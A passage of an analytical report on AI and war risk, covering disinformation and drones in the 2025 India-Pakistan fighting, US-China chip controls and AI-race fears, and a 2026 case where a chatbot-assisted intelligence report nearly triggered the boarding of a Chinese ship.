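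False stories also spread on the Pakistani side, including reports that Indian soldiers had raised a white flag and that Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot, Shivangi Singh. Social media users made AI pictures and videos of her in custody. Pakistan's government had blocked X for months but lifted the ban as the fighting began. Both Indian and Pakistani news outlets said the government wanted its citizens to answer India's version of events.

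Much of this was disinformation in the strict sense, because the people spreading it did not care whether it was true. One Indian account with more than 460,000 followers wrote, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it."

Some of the most striking fakes were made with AI. One video used a cloned voice to show Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat. In another, which an Indian journalist and a television channel both shared, the army's chief spokesman appeared to admit losing two fighter jets. RNZ (2025) reported that one convincing deepfake reached mainstream news debates before it was exposed. But most of the false material was much cruder. The most common kind was old footage, including scenes of bombing in Gaza, the war in Ukraine and a plane crash in Philadelphia that was passed off as Karachi's port in flames. Clips from military video games were also common.

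Khan, Raj and Khan gathered 1,200 posts from several platforms. Of the 437 on X, 179 (41%) came from verified accounts, and only 73 (17%) carried a Community Note, a correction written by other users. An AI-generated picture of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi had 9.6 million views and no note. A clip from a flight simulator, supposedly showing Pakistani jets being shot down, had 2.2 million views. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) also found false claims on X that reached millions of views without moderation.

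These percentages describe the sample, not X as a whole. The researchers began with claims that fact-checkers had already identified, so they were likely to miss falsehoods that nobody had checked. They also published within weeks, before some corrections could appear. A view may come from someone who scrolled past a post or did not believe it.

*Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a longer study for Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, covers six platforms from May to December 2025. It lists popular YouTube channels that posted false or hateful material about the conflict. One channel accounts for 48.5 million of the 48.9 million views in the list, so the number of false posts is a poor guide to how many people saw them. The study does not measure how common disinformation was or whether it changed public opinion.

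### Did any of it change a decision?

False material could make war more likely by misleading leaders, by increasing the public backlash they would face for backing down, or by making true statements harder to believe. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

No published evidence shows that either government ordered an attack because of a fabricated story or image. Some politicians shared false pictures, but they were not choosing targets. The false story of a radiation leak in Pakistan began to spread widely on 12 May, two days after the ceasefire, so it cannot have influenced the fighting.

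False news reports may have alarmed Pakistani officers in one case. An Indian journalist reported that on the morning of 10 May they used the hotline to ask about an imminent attack on Karachi's port, which Indian channels had already claimed was in ruins. But Indian warships were at sea, which explains the officers' worry just as well, and Clary warns that the journalist may have got the details of the call wrong. If the report is accurate, the officers were sensible to ask. An error inside an intelligence service, whether made by a person or an AI system, could be harder to catch than a false news report.

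**Making it harder to back down.** Khan, Raj and Khan write that disinformation pushed leaders into more rigid positions, but they did not test this. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, James Johnson goes further, blaming disinformation for inflaming Indian opinion in 2019 and leading to the airstrike on Pakistan. But the Pulwama bombing had killed 40 people shortly before an election, and Johnson offers no evidence that India would have held back without the false stories. He also says the effects of such techniques in a nuclear crisis are "empirically untested".

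The best example from 2025 is an official denial that involved no AI. Pakistan said it had sent no drones on the night of 7 May, so India's response looked like new aggression. Clary reports that some members of Pakistan's elite complained privately that day that their government should already have hit back. Their complaints are evidence of pressure to retaliate, but nobody has shown that the pressure influenced Munir.

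The effect of a false story depends on what it is about. A false report of an attack gives people a reason to demand retaliation, and some Indian channels reported a suicide bombing in Rajouri that the authorities never confirmed. A false report of victory may instead make a ceasefire easier to accept, because people who think they have won can agree to one without feeling humiliated. Both governments declared victory, and their publics could believe them. McClafferty counts face-saving stories among the things that helped to end the crisis.

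Public feeling was also more mixed than the viral posts suggest. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) quotes a popular comment posted in the main Pakistani forum as the strikes began, asking people to "look after each other and your own families". Two days later, a popular comment in the Indian forum questioned India's government. Neither Reddit users nor the accounts that spread fake victories are very typical of the two countries.

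There is somewhat better evidence that fabricated news made the truth harder to believe. Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, who should have been better than most people at telling reliable reports from unreliable ones, told McClafferty that they had struggled to do so because there were so many contradictory claims. OONI's *Information Controls in India and Pakistan During the May 2025 Conflict* found that both governments blocked news outlets in the name of fighting disinformation, which also removed some of the reporting that people could have used to check official claims.

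Fabricated news matters most when a government needs its rival to believe what it says. India said on 7 May that it had hit only terrorist sites and would stop if Pakistan did. But the evidence shows only that observers were confused. Pakistan's leaders had their own radar and damage reports, and their long distrust of India would have made them doubt its assurances even without the fabricated news.

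### Weapons without crews

Neither country had used drones on this scale against the other before, so the conflict is also a test of how uncrewed weapons affect restraint. One common argument is that they make attacks politically easier, because a government that sends a drone doesn't risk a pilot's life and so has less reason to hold back.

But the same feature could make retaliation less likely. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games in which national security professionals lost either a drone or a crewed aircraft. They tended to respond with more restraint when they lost a drone, because nobody had died.

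The events of 2025 partly support both arguments. On 8 and 9 May each side said the other had lost dozens of drones, and neither treated its own losses as a reason to escalate. Clary found no sign that crewed aircraft from either side entered the other's airspace during the four days. In 2019 both sides had used crewed jets, and India had to worry about a pilot Pakistan had captured.

However, Lin-Greenberg's games were about losing a drone, and a country under attack from drones is in a different position. India's director of air operations said India struck Pakistani air bases on 10 May because, after "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones, it was time to strike "where it would hurt". The drones had done little damage, but hundreds of them over two nights still led India to escalate. India may have wanted to hit the bases anyway after losing planes on 7 May.

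Drones also let Pakistan deny its attacks, because there was no pilot to capture, and its denials helped make an exchange of attacks look like Indian aggression. A captured pilot is a danger in a crisis, but in 2019 Pakistan had also been able to show goodwill by returning one, which it could not do with a drone. India's drones were attacking the radars that protected Pakistan from Indian aircraft and missiles, and each success made a larger Indian attack more likely to work. In the bargaining model, India was improving its odds during the crisis, which gave Pakistan a reason to act before its defences got any weaker.

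On this evidence, drones make an exchange easier to start and its losses easier to tolerate, but they do not keep it small. One conflict is not enough to tell whether crewed aircraft would have done better or worse at limiting the fighting.

### A deliberate attack

India's opening strikes were deliberate. Its leaders had fifteen days to prepare, chose targets for their political meaning and announced what they had done. Pakistan also chose to keep fighting after 7 May. McClafferty judges that deliberate escalation drove the crisis, and Clary agrees that both sides tried to control how far they went. The fighting stayed limited, as both governments wanted.

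India's strike on Nur Khan carried the greatest danger of inadvertent escalation, because Pakistan could have taken it as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear command. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that the strike was not aimed at nuclear facilities, and one said it was meant to show that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Clary thinks India stayed "several doors away" from the nuclear door, but says there is too little evidence to know how Pakistan understood the strike.

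The broken ties probably made fighting somewhat more likely and each side's signals harder to read. India had ended Pakistan's trade privileges in 2019 and suspended the water treaty within a day of the Pahalgam attack, so by May 2025 it had few penalties left short of force. Pakistan had little trade with India to lose, and the two governments had fewer diplomats to explain what they meant.

But India also struck across the Line of Control in 2016, after an attack that killed 19 soldiers, when the trade privileges and the water treaty were still in force. After Pahalgam, as Clary points out, people debated how India would attack, not whether it would. Modi's government had made retaliation its policy, which explains the opening strikes better than the loss of any restraint does. The loss of ties was mostly a result of the same hostility.

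Nuclear weapons may have encouraged the fighting. McClafferty thinks the crisis fits what strategists call the stability-instability paradox, in which rivals feel free to fight small wars because both are sure that neither wants a nuclear one. Most Pakistani experts reject this description. Pakistan's policy is to threaten nuclear use early enough to deter a large conventional attack, and they argue that the policy worked, since India stopped where it did. Indian experts cite the four-day conflict as proof that India can strike Pakistan without provoking a nuclear response.

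The hotline between the two armies was one of the few channels left after India and Pakistan cut ties, and they used it to agree the ceasefire. It still took American help to get India to answer.

### Since the ceasefire

The two countries have restored few of the broken ties. Pakistan's airspace was still closed to Indian airlines, according to a study by Khan, Khan and colleagues published in August 2026. Pakistan now celebrates its victory every 16 May. Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year After Pahalgam*, compares the two countries' conflicting accounts of the crisis and asks how the differences could affect the next one.

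Those accounts could make the next crisis more dangerous. In the earlier bargaining example without trade, the two sides could settle only if their estimates of one side's chance of winning differed by no more than 0.20. Suppose India now puts its chance of winning at 0.70 and Pakistan, remembering the planes it shot down, puts India's chance at 0.45. The gap of 0.25 is too wide for a settlement. With the trade in that example, they could still settle, because the limit would be 0.50. These numbers are invented, and generals on both sides know more about their losses than the public does, but leaders who have told voters they won will find it hard to act as if they hadn't.

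Modi said in May 2025 that India would answer any future terrorist attack and would not distinguish between the attackers and a government that sponsored them. A militant group could therefore start the next round of fighting, whatever Pakistan's leaders intended. One of McClafferty's interviewees expected that round to begin at the level of violence where the last one stopped, with missile strikes on air bases. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) adds that India and Pakistan now have rival great powers behind them for the first time.

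## The United States and China: chips, trade and the fear of an AI lead

The United States and China have been cutting some of their economic ties since 2018 without going to war. They still trade on a large scale, and Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. But they disagree about Taiwan, which China claims and the United States arms. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, which companies use to build AI systems, and some people in Washington think the country with the best AI could dominate its rivals. So the economic ties that discourage war are weakening, as they were between Japan and the United States in 1941, and some people expect power to shift, as they did in Europe before 1914.

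### Tariffs, chips and rare earths

The first Trump administration began raising tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, mainly to protect American industry and change Chinese trade practices. American imports from China fell from about $540 billion that year to about $440 billion in 2024. In April 2025, early in Trump's second term, the two governments raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%, then lowered them within weeks.

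Chips became a separate dispute in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models. American policy has shifted back and forth since. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, in April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling one of the last AI chips it could still export to China. Trump reversed the decision that July in return for a share of the revenue.

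China has responded by restricting mineral exports. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare earths that chip and car makers need. Ganglani (2026) notes in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the disruption threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and its export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

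Dependence on Chinese minerals therefore restrained the United States, at least in a trade dispute. It also gave the United States a reason to find other suppliers, just as the chip controls gave China a reason to make its own chips. Each government wants to depend less on the other while keeping the other dependent. If both become self-sufficient, they will have little trade left to lose.

### A truce and a new rule

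Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea in late 2025. Trump lowered tariffs, and China promised to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, buy American soybeans again and pause its rare-earth controls. The two governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, but it has not stopped smaller restrictions. Seth (2026) reported in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* that China added ten American companies to its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement in June 2026.

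A larger one came on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, when a new American chip rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could get around the existing limits by renting American chips in other countries over the internet. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, which is small for an AI data centre. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

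The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. Strict enforcement could deprive China of close to 40% of the computing power it was on course to have. As with Japan's oil in 1941, the severity of the restriction depends partly on the officials who issue the licences. But installed chips, unlike oil, are not used up, and China makes some of its own. A country short of chips falls behind gradually, so it does not face a date after which it can no longer fight.

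China's response has been mild so far. Its commerce ministry complained that the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports, when it could have let the suspension lapse without announcing a new measure. A researcher at the ministry told The Straits Times that China was being patient because American agencies have "different practices". IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) also describes the Trump administration as divided over how far to restrict China's access to technology.

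The Shenzhen meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). It produced no tariff changes (China Briefing, *Shenzhen APEC 2026*, 2026). China still charges an extra 10% on American goods and has suspended a further 24% until January, according to EconoTimes' *APEC Trade and AI Agenda Coincides with Separate Trump-Xi-Putin Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December. The United States expects to finish an investigation into Chinese overcapacity by the end of the year, and it could lead to new tariffs.

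### Taiwan's chips as a restraint or a prize

Many analysts say Taiwan has a "silicon shield". A war over the island would probably stop chip production at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and damage the American and Chinese economies, so both governments have a reason to avoid one. Others argue that the chips make the island more worth fighting over, since whoever controlled the factories could supply itself and cut off its rival.

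The two claims depend on different assumptions about what would happen to the factories. Suppose the island is worth 100 to each side apart from its chips, and in peacetime each side also gets chips worth 20. Apart from any effect on chips, a war would leave each side worse off by 10. The table shows how wide the bargaining range is under different assumptions.

| Effect of a war on the chip supply | Width of the bargaining range |
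| --- | --- |
| War destroys the factories | 60 |
| The factories survive, and the winner keeps its own supply and cuts off the loser | 40 |
| As above, and the winner also gains 20 from the loser's shortage | 20 |
| War destroys the factories, but only the United States relied on them | 40 |

Without the chips, the range would be 20 wide. The chips therefore narrow it only if the factories survive and the winner gains more from its rival's shortage than in the third row. This seems unlikely. The factories need machines from the Netherlands, materials from Japan, foreign software and thousands of skilled engineers, and an occupying army could not count on any of them. China also claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC existed, so the chips cannot be the main reason it wants the island.

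The last row is more worrying because American export controls make that situation more likely. The fewer of Taiwan's best AI chips China can buy, the less it loses if a war destroys the factories. It might even gain if the United States lost more. China still buys large numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan, so this restraint has weakened but not disappeared.

The United States is also reducing its own dependence on chips made in Taiwan. In 2022 Congress approved about $39 billion in subsidies for chip plants, and TSMC has since begun production in Arizona and Japan, though it still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan. The plants are meant to protect supplies in a war or an earthquake, which is a sensible aim. But they would also make a war over Taiwan less damaging to Americans, which weakens the restraint on them. Americans would have less reason to defend the island too, and if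 Chinese leaders noticed this, they might think an attack less risky.

The economists Thierry Mayer, Isabelle Méjean and Mathias Thoenig study this trade-off in *The Fragmentation Paradox* by combining a model of world trade with one of bargaining between rivals. In the combined model, a country that depends less on its rival suffers less if war comes, but war becomes more likely. The earlier example in which A did not know how much B would suffer gives the same result. Such models show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size, because two large nuclear powers have never fought a full-scale war against which to check the numbers.

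### An AI lead as a shift in power

American experts estimate that China is six months or less behind the United States in the most advanced AI models, though probably years behind in making the chips for them. A six-month lead would matter little with most weapons, but it could matter with AI if AI systems take over improving AI, so that a small lead quickly grows into a large one. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. It might produce superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, which some writers think would give the country that had it a decisive advantage over all others.

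*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers whether a country that feared such an advantage would start a preventive war. The argument is another case of the commitment problem. Chinese leaders would only have to believe that the United States would soon be able to dictate terms, and that nothing it promised now would bind it then. American leaders could reason the same way if China were ahead. Either side might sabotage or bomb the other's data centres while it still could.

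Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's AI programme. They find it hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres over something that looks harmless, but they do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see an intelligence explosion in a rival's laboratories.

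Their first reason has become weaker, because the two countries' leaders are no longer ignoring superintelligence. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed it in Shenzhen, without going into what it means. It also reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but gives no terms. Talking about superintelligence does not necessarily mean they are ready to fight over it.

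The other two reasons are stronger, and they reinforce each other. Suppose leaders think domination by a rival would be as bad as nuclear war. They see a 10% chance that the rival's AI programme will lead to domination, and an even chance that bombing its data centres would prevent this. Bombing then makes sense only if its chance of starting a nuclear war is below about 5%. It is hard to see how anyone could be confident that an attack on American or Chinese soil carries so little risk. But if the leaders put the chance of domination at 50%, they would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to one in three. The danger therefore depends on how likely they think domination is, and a sudden, visible jump in a rival's AI could make it seem much more likely.

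In the earlier example of shifting power, once trade had ended, the declining state would attack if it thought the shift was more than 75% likely. If the United States cuts its trade with China while talking about winning the AI race, it weakens a restraint on war and makes China more afraid of an American lead.

Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. A blockade of the island would slow American AI development without a strike on American territory, and China could present it as part of an old dispute. A blockade is therefore more plausible than an attack on data centres in Virginia or Texas, but it could still lead to war between the two countries.

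China may not be racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that it is trying to get there first, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people linked to the United States created almost all of the narrative of a race. They also doubt that the United States has consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This makes a Chinese preventive war less likely today. That could change if Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States is racing for dominance, because they may then feel that they have to race as well.

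### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

An AI lead would be decisive only if it protected its owner from nuclear retaliation, because otherwise the weaker country could still destroy the stronger one's cities. Some analysts fear that AI could comb through huge amounts of sensor data to find missile submarines and mobile launchers, so that an attacker could destroy them all at once. Others think it could design a missile defence that lets nothing through. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that superintelligent AI could locate a rival's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

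Fearon has replied that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure but give reasons to think he may be right. Submarines hide hundreds of feet down in a vast ocean, and physics limits how much useful sound travels through churning seawater, however advanced the listening system is. Nuclear weapons are old and simple, and nobody can hack them directly because they are not on a network, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be easier to attack.

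The attacker also has to succeed almost completely. If it destroyed 90% of a rival's 600 warheads, roughly the size of China's arsenal, and its missile defence stopped 90% of the rest, six would still get through. To bring the expected number below one, both figures would have to be about 96%, and the attacker could not test either in advance. The United States has more warheads, many of them at sea, so China has more reason to worry about whether it could retaliate. This gives China a motive to enlarge its arsenal besides any wish for equality.

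Fearon's argument is the better one for the near future. The claim that a superintelligence could do anything can't be tested against evidence, and Rendall and colleagues come close to conceding this when they compare people speculating about superintelligence to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But Fearon's argument concerns AI's actual capabilities, and leaders act on their beliefs about those capabilities, which may be wrong. In 1983, for example, Soviet planners worried about a missile that probably could not reach Moscow.

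Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make governments quick to use their weapons in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes how this could happen. AI speeds up the detection and analysis of threats, so leaders expect the other side to move fast and feel they have to move first. A government that waits to check its information may look weak or indecisive. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so the two sides can easily disagree about who is ahead.

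Some precautions against a disarming strike would make retaliation more certain but also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Goldstein and Salib mention letting more people order a launch, in case an AI-guided drone kills the president, and building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. A false belief about AI could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war even if no government attempted a first strike.

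Even if nuclear deterrence holds, the country that leads in AI could become much better at winning wars that do not threaten a nuclear rival's survival. Goldstein and Salib expect that country to fight more proxy wars, and they doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. After the fighting between India and Pakistan, experts debated the stability-instability paradox, the idea that nuclear deterrence can make smaller wars more likely. With an AI lead, the paradox would apply on a larger scale.

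Public statements by American officials may add to Chinese fears. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, has said it would not be misplaced to describe AI's capabilities as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The government called its November chip rule a measure to protect "American Super Intelligence Technology". Chinese planners also read such language, which may help win support for export controls at home.

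### Promises of restraint

If fear of a future American advantage could lead to war, the United States could try to reassure its rivals now. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how it could promise not to "trample" other countries, meaning to use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that reassuring China would be in the United States' own interest, because it would suffer badly in a preventive war even if it won.

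They see two main obstacles to making such a promise believable. The first is the size of the power shift. A president who breaks a promise usually loses trust abroad and faces criticism at home, but a country that could dominate the world might not care. American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to China. The second is that governments change. Chinese leaders might believe the current president and still fear the next one, or fear that so much power would change the current one's mind.

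But a promise can be useful even if a rival doesn't fully believe it. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use one to trample other countries. If China thinks each of these has a 50% chance, given the one before, the overall chance of being trampled is 12.5%. A promise that halved the last of the three probabilities would lower the overall chance to about 6%. In the earlier example of bombing data centres, the highest risk of nuclear war worth accepting would then fall from about 7% to just over 3%.

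This is the most convincing part of their case, and it also shows when the strategy would fail. During a visible intelligence explosion, the first two doubts would disappear and everything would depend on the third. The United States would therefore have to build trust before it had a clear lead. They discuss measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into AI models' specifications and changing the rules on who in the government may use powerful AI. A later government could undo most such measures. They also discuss more speculative ones, including systems that would degrade automatically. These might be harder to undo, but they depend partly on technology that does not exist.

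### Chips that prove how people use them

Inspectors could count warheads under New START, but walking around a data centre does not show them what an AI system is learning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building the inspection into the chips. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and block uses that an agreement forbids. A warhead inspection shows only what a country has on the day of the visit, but chips that block forbidden uses could also make its promises about the future more believable. In principle, the scheme therefore addresses the commitment problem as well as the lack of information.

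The rivals would first have to trust the hardware. China would suspect a hidden weakness in an American design, and some people have speculated that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each chip two guard processors, one made by each bloc, and shutting the chip down if their answers differ. The hardware could also have two protective cases, one inside the other, with each bloc building one. This would cost more, and the two blocs would still have to agree on the mechanism that compares the answers.

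Someone would also have to check that factories had not tampered with the devices. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one in every thousand finished devices in great detail. The calculation below assumes that these tests always detect a compromised device.

| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

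A government would need many compromised devices to train a powerful model in secret, so it would run a serious risk of detection. Stealing a finished model might take only one compromised device, which sampling would almost certainly miss. The scheme therefore also relies on safeguards such as cameras in factories, a register of chips and intelligence agencies.

The system would also have to deal with chips already sold without guard processors, and with any that a government makes in secret. Better algorithms could eventually let people build dangerous AI with less hardware. The current chip controls also make an agreement harder by encouraging China to build its own supply chain. China would then have to open its factories to inspection, whereas today the United States and its allies control much of the technology for the best chips.

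The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that some Chinese officials have talked privately about a form of AI arms control. It quotes Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, as saying that China seems more interested in this than in nuclear arms control. A country that thinks it is behind has reason to want limits, but also reason to suspect that the country ahead will use inspections to keep it behind.

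### Weaker restraints, but no war

Both governments chose to loosen their economic ties. Washington wanted to protect its industries and keep advanced computing power from the Chinese military, while Beijing wanted to retaliate and depend less on a hostile supplier. Neither seems to have done so to prepare for war. But American officials treat AI as a source of military power, so it would be unsurprising if Chinese leaders saw the chip controls as an attempt to keep China weak. Copeland's work suggests watching expectations of future trade more closely than current sales. Repeated bans, reversals and short truces give China little reason to rely on American chips, even in years when it can buy them.

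The losses could raise the risk of war by making a fight over Taiwan less damaging, and by making the future look worse to whichever side thinks it is falling behind. Nobody has shown that either effect has brought the two countries closer to war. The obvious alternative explanation for any future war is the dispute over Taiwan itself. China's claim to the island is far older than the chip controls, and a Taiwanese move towards independence could start a crisis whatever the state of trade or AI. In such a crisis, chips and the AI race would matter mainly by affecting how much each side was willing to risk.

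Several restraints are still in place. Each country can retaliate with nuclear weapons, each still needs things the other sells, and their leaders keep meeting. Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027. But the trade truce runs out on 10 January unless the two governments renew it, and by mid-February data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies will need an American licence to continue. If officials refuse most of those licences, China will have to decide whether to bring back its limits on minerals.

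## AI inside crisis decisions: a false intelligence report and simulated crises

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. Officials discovered the error after military aircraft had taken off. The chatbot was already in use, whereas fears of an AI lead are mostly about systems that nobody has built yet.

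### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) recounts it in some detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.

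Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to stop the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and learned how the analyst had produced it. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

| Step | What happened | Which check failed or worked |
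| --- | --- | --- |
| Question to the chatbot | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | The analyst did not notice |
| Formatting | AI turned the answer into a standard report | Officials learned only later that AI had produced the contents |
| Circulation | The report spread through the military | The military had no single standard for verifying AI output |
| Preparation | Aircraft took off and a boarding party got ready | Commanders had not yet gone back to the underlying intelligence |
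| Final review | Officials examined the report | They found the error and stopped the operation |

Preparing the boarding before checking the evidence may have been reasonable, since a boarding party takes time to assemble and a few aircraft are much easier to call back than the German army was in 1914. It is less clear why officials looked again. The military had at least one dependable safeguard if it reviews the evidence before every boarding, but it was lucky if somebody just happened to be suspicious. Relying on luck would be worrying because, The Maritime Executive reports, CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before.

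### What rests on unnamed sources

The whole account depends on four people CNN did not name. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that two of them said armed personnel were planning to board the ship, and the other two said aircraft were in the air. It also says a Special Operations Command analyst discovered the error, whereas the other accounts credit officials who reviewed the report.

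CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer its questions. Many other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN and so add no independent evidence.

Accounts from four people describing different parts of the operation are reasonable evidence that the military prepared a boarding and cancelled it, but weaker evidence of what went wrong with the chatbot. It may have hallucinated, meaning it produced a plausible statement without any basis. It may also have repeated an error from a website or misread an intercept, or the analyst may have asked a leading question. A better model might prevent a hallucination but would help less if the source was false.

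### Would a boarding have started a war?

The source who told CNN that the report "almost started a war" was probably exaggerating. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors in a Saudi port found no such chemicals on board. The United States refused to apologise, and China was furious, but there was no fighting.

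As the *Yinhe* case shows, intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before they had chatbots, so wartime haste may have contributed as much to the 2026 incident as the software did. Still, AI seems to have made the mistake easier to make, because one person could turn a manifest into a finished report without a colleague's agreement.

The 2026 plan was more dangerous than the 1993 inspection, to which China had consented. Armed Americans would have boarded a Chinese ship during a regional war, and someone might have resisted. Chinese leaders could also have found out quickly that the accusation was false. They would have had good reason to think it was a pretext, since they had little reason to suspect that a chatbot was responsible.

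The usual categories of escalation fit this case badly. The boarding looks deliberate because it would have been authorised and everyone involved could see that China would object, but the commanders would have been acting on false information that came at least partly from a technical failure. In 1967, Egypt's military leadership received an accurate correction to a false warning and ignored it. The American officials in 2026 acted on the correction they received, perhaps because they had no other reason to want the boarding.

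Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the technology industry worries about AI turning against humanity while neglecting this more immediate danger. Biddle is right that people were supervising the chatbot the whole time. Biddle also claims that the incident could have led to human extinction, but skips most of the steps between a boarding and a nuclear war. During those steps, two governments that did not want to fight would have had chances to stop.

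China's state press reacted calmly. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quoted Chinese analysts who used the story to call for joint work on AI safety. Shen Yi, a researcher at Fudan University, warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. The Chinese response might have been very different if Americans had boarded the ship.

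### Why people accept the answer

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment on it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national security setting and received advice from a human or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

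The participants were members of the public, so trained analysts may behave differently. But the finding suggests that a short course on how chatbots work could lead some people to trust them too much.

The commanders in the ship case also did not know they were getting AI advice, a condition that experiments on such advice often leave out. They saw an ordinary intelligence report. Readers normally take that format as a sign that a professional has weighed the sources, but AI can now reproduce it when no one has. Even a commander who distrusted chatbots would have had no obvious reason to be careful.

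A chatbot that is right nearly all the time can also produce mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose one ship in a thousand carries weapons components, and a chatbot classifies 99% of ships correctly, whether or not they carry any. For every 100,000 ships, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 that carry components and wrongly flag 999 of the others, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. If analysts asked only about ships that already had a one in ten chance of carrying components, about 92% of the alarms would be real. A commander who hears that the chatbot is 99% accurate therefore also needs to know why the analyst asked about this ship.

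False alarms can also make people ignore true ones. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports an August speech by Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command. He said that AI had made intelligence work faster and allowed missions that would once have been impossible, but warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. An analyst's honest mistake can also weaken that confidence, so commanders may hesitate over the next report about a Chinese ship even if it is correct.

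### Speed and supervision

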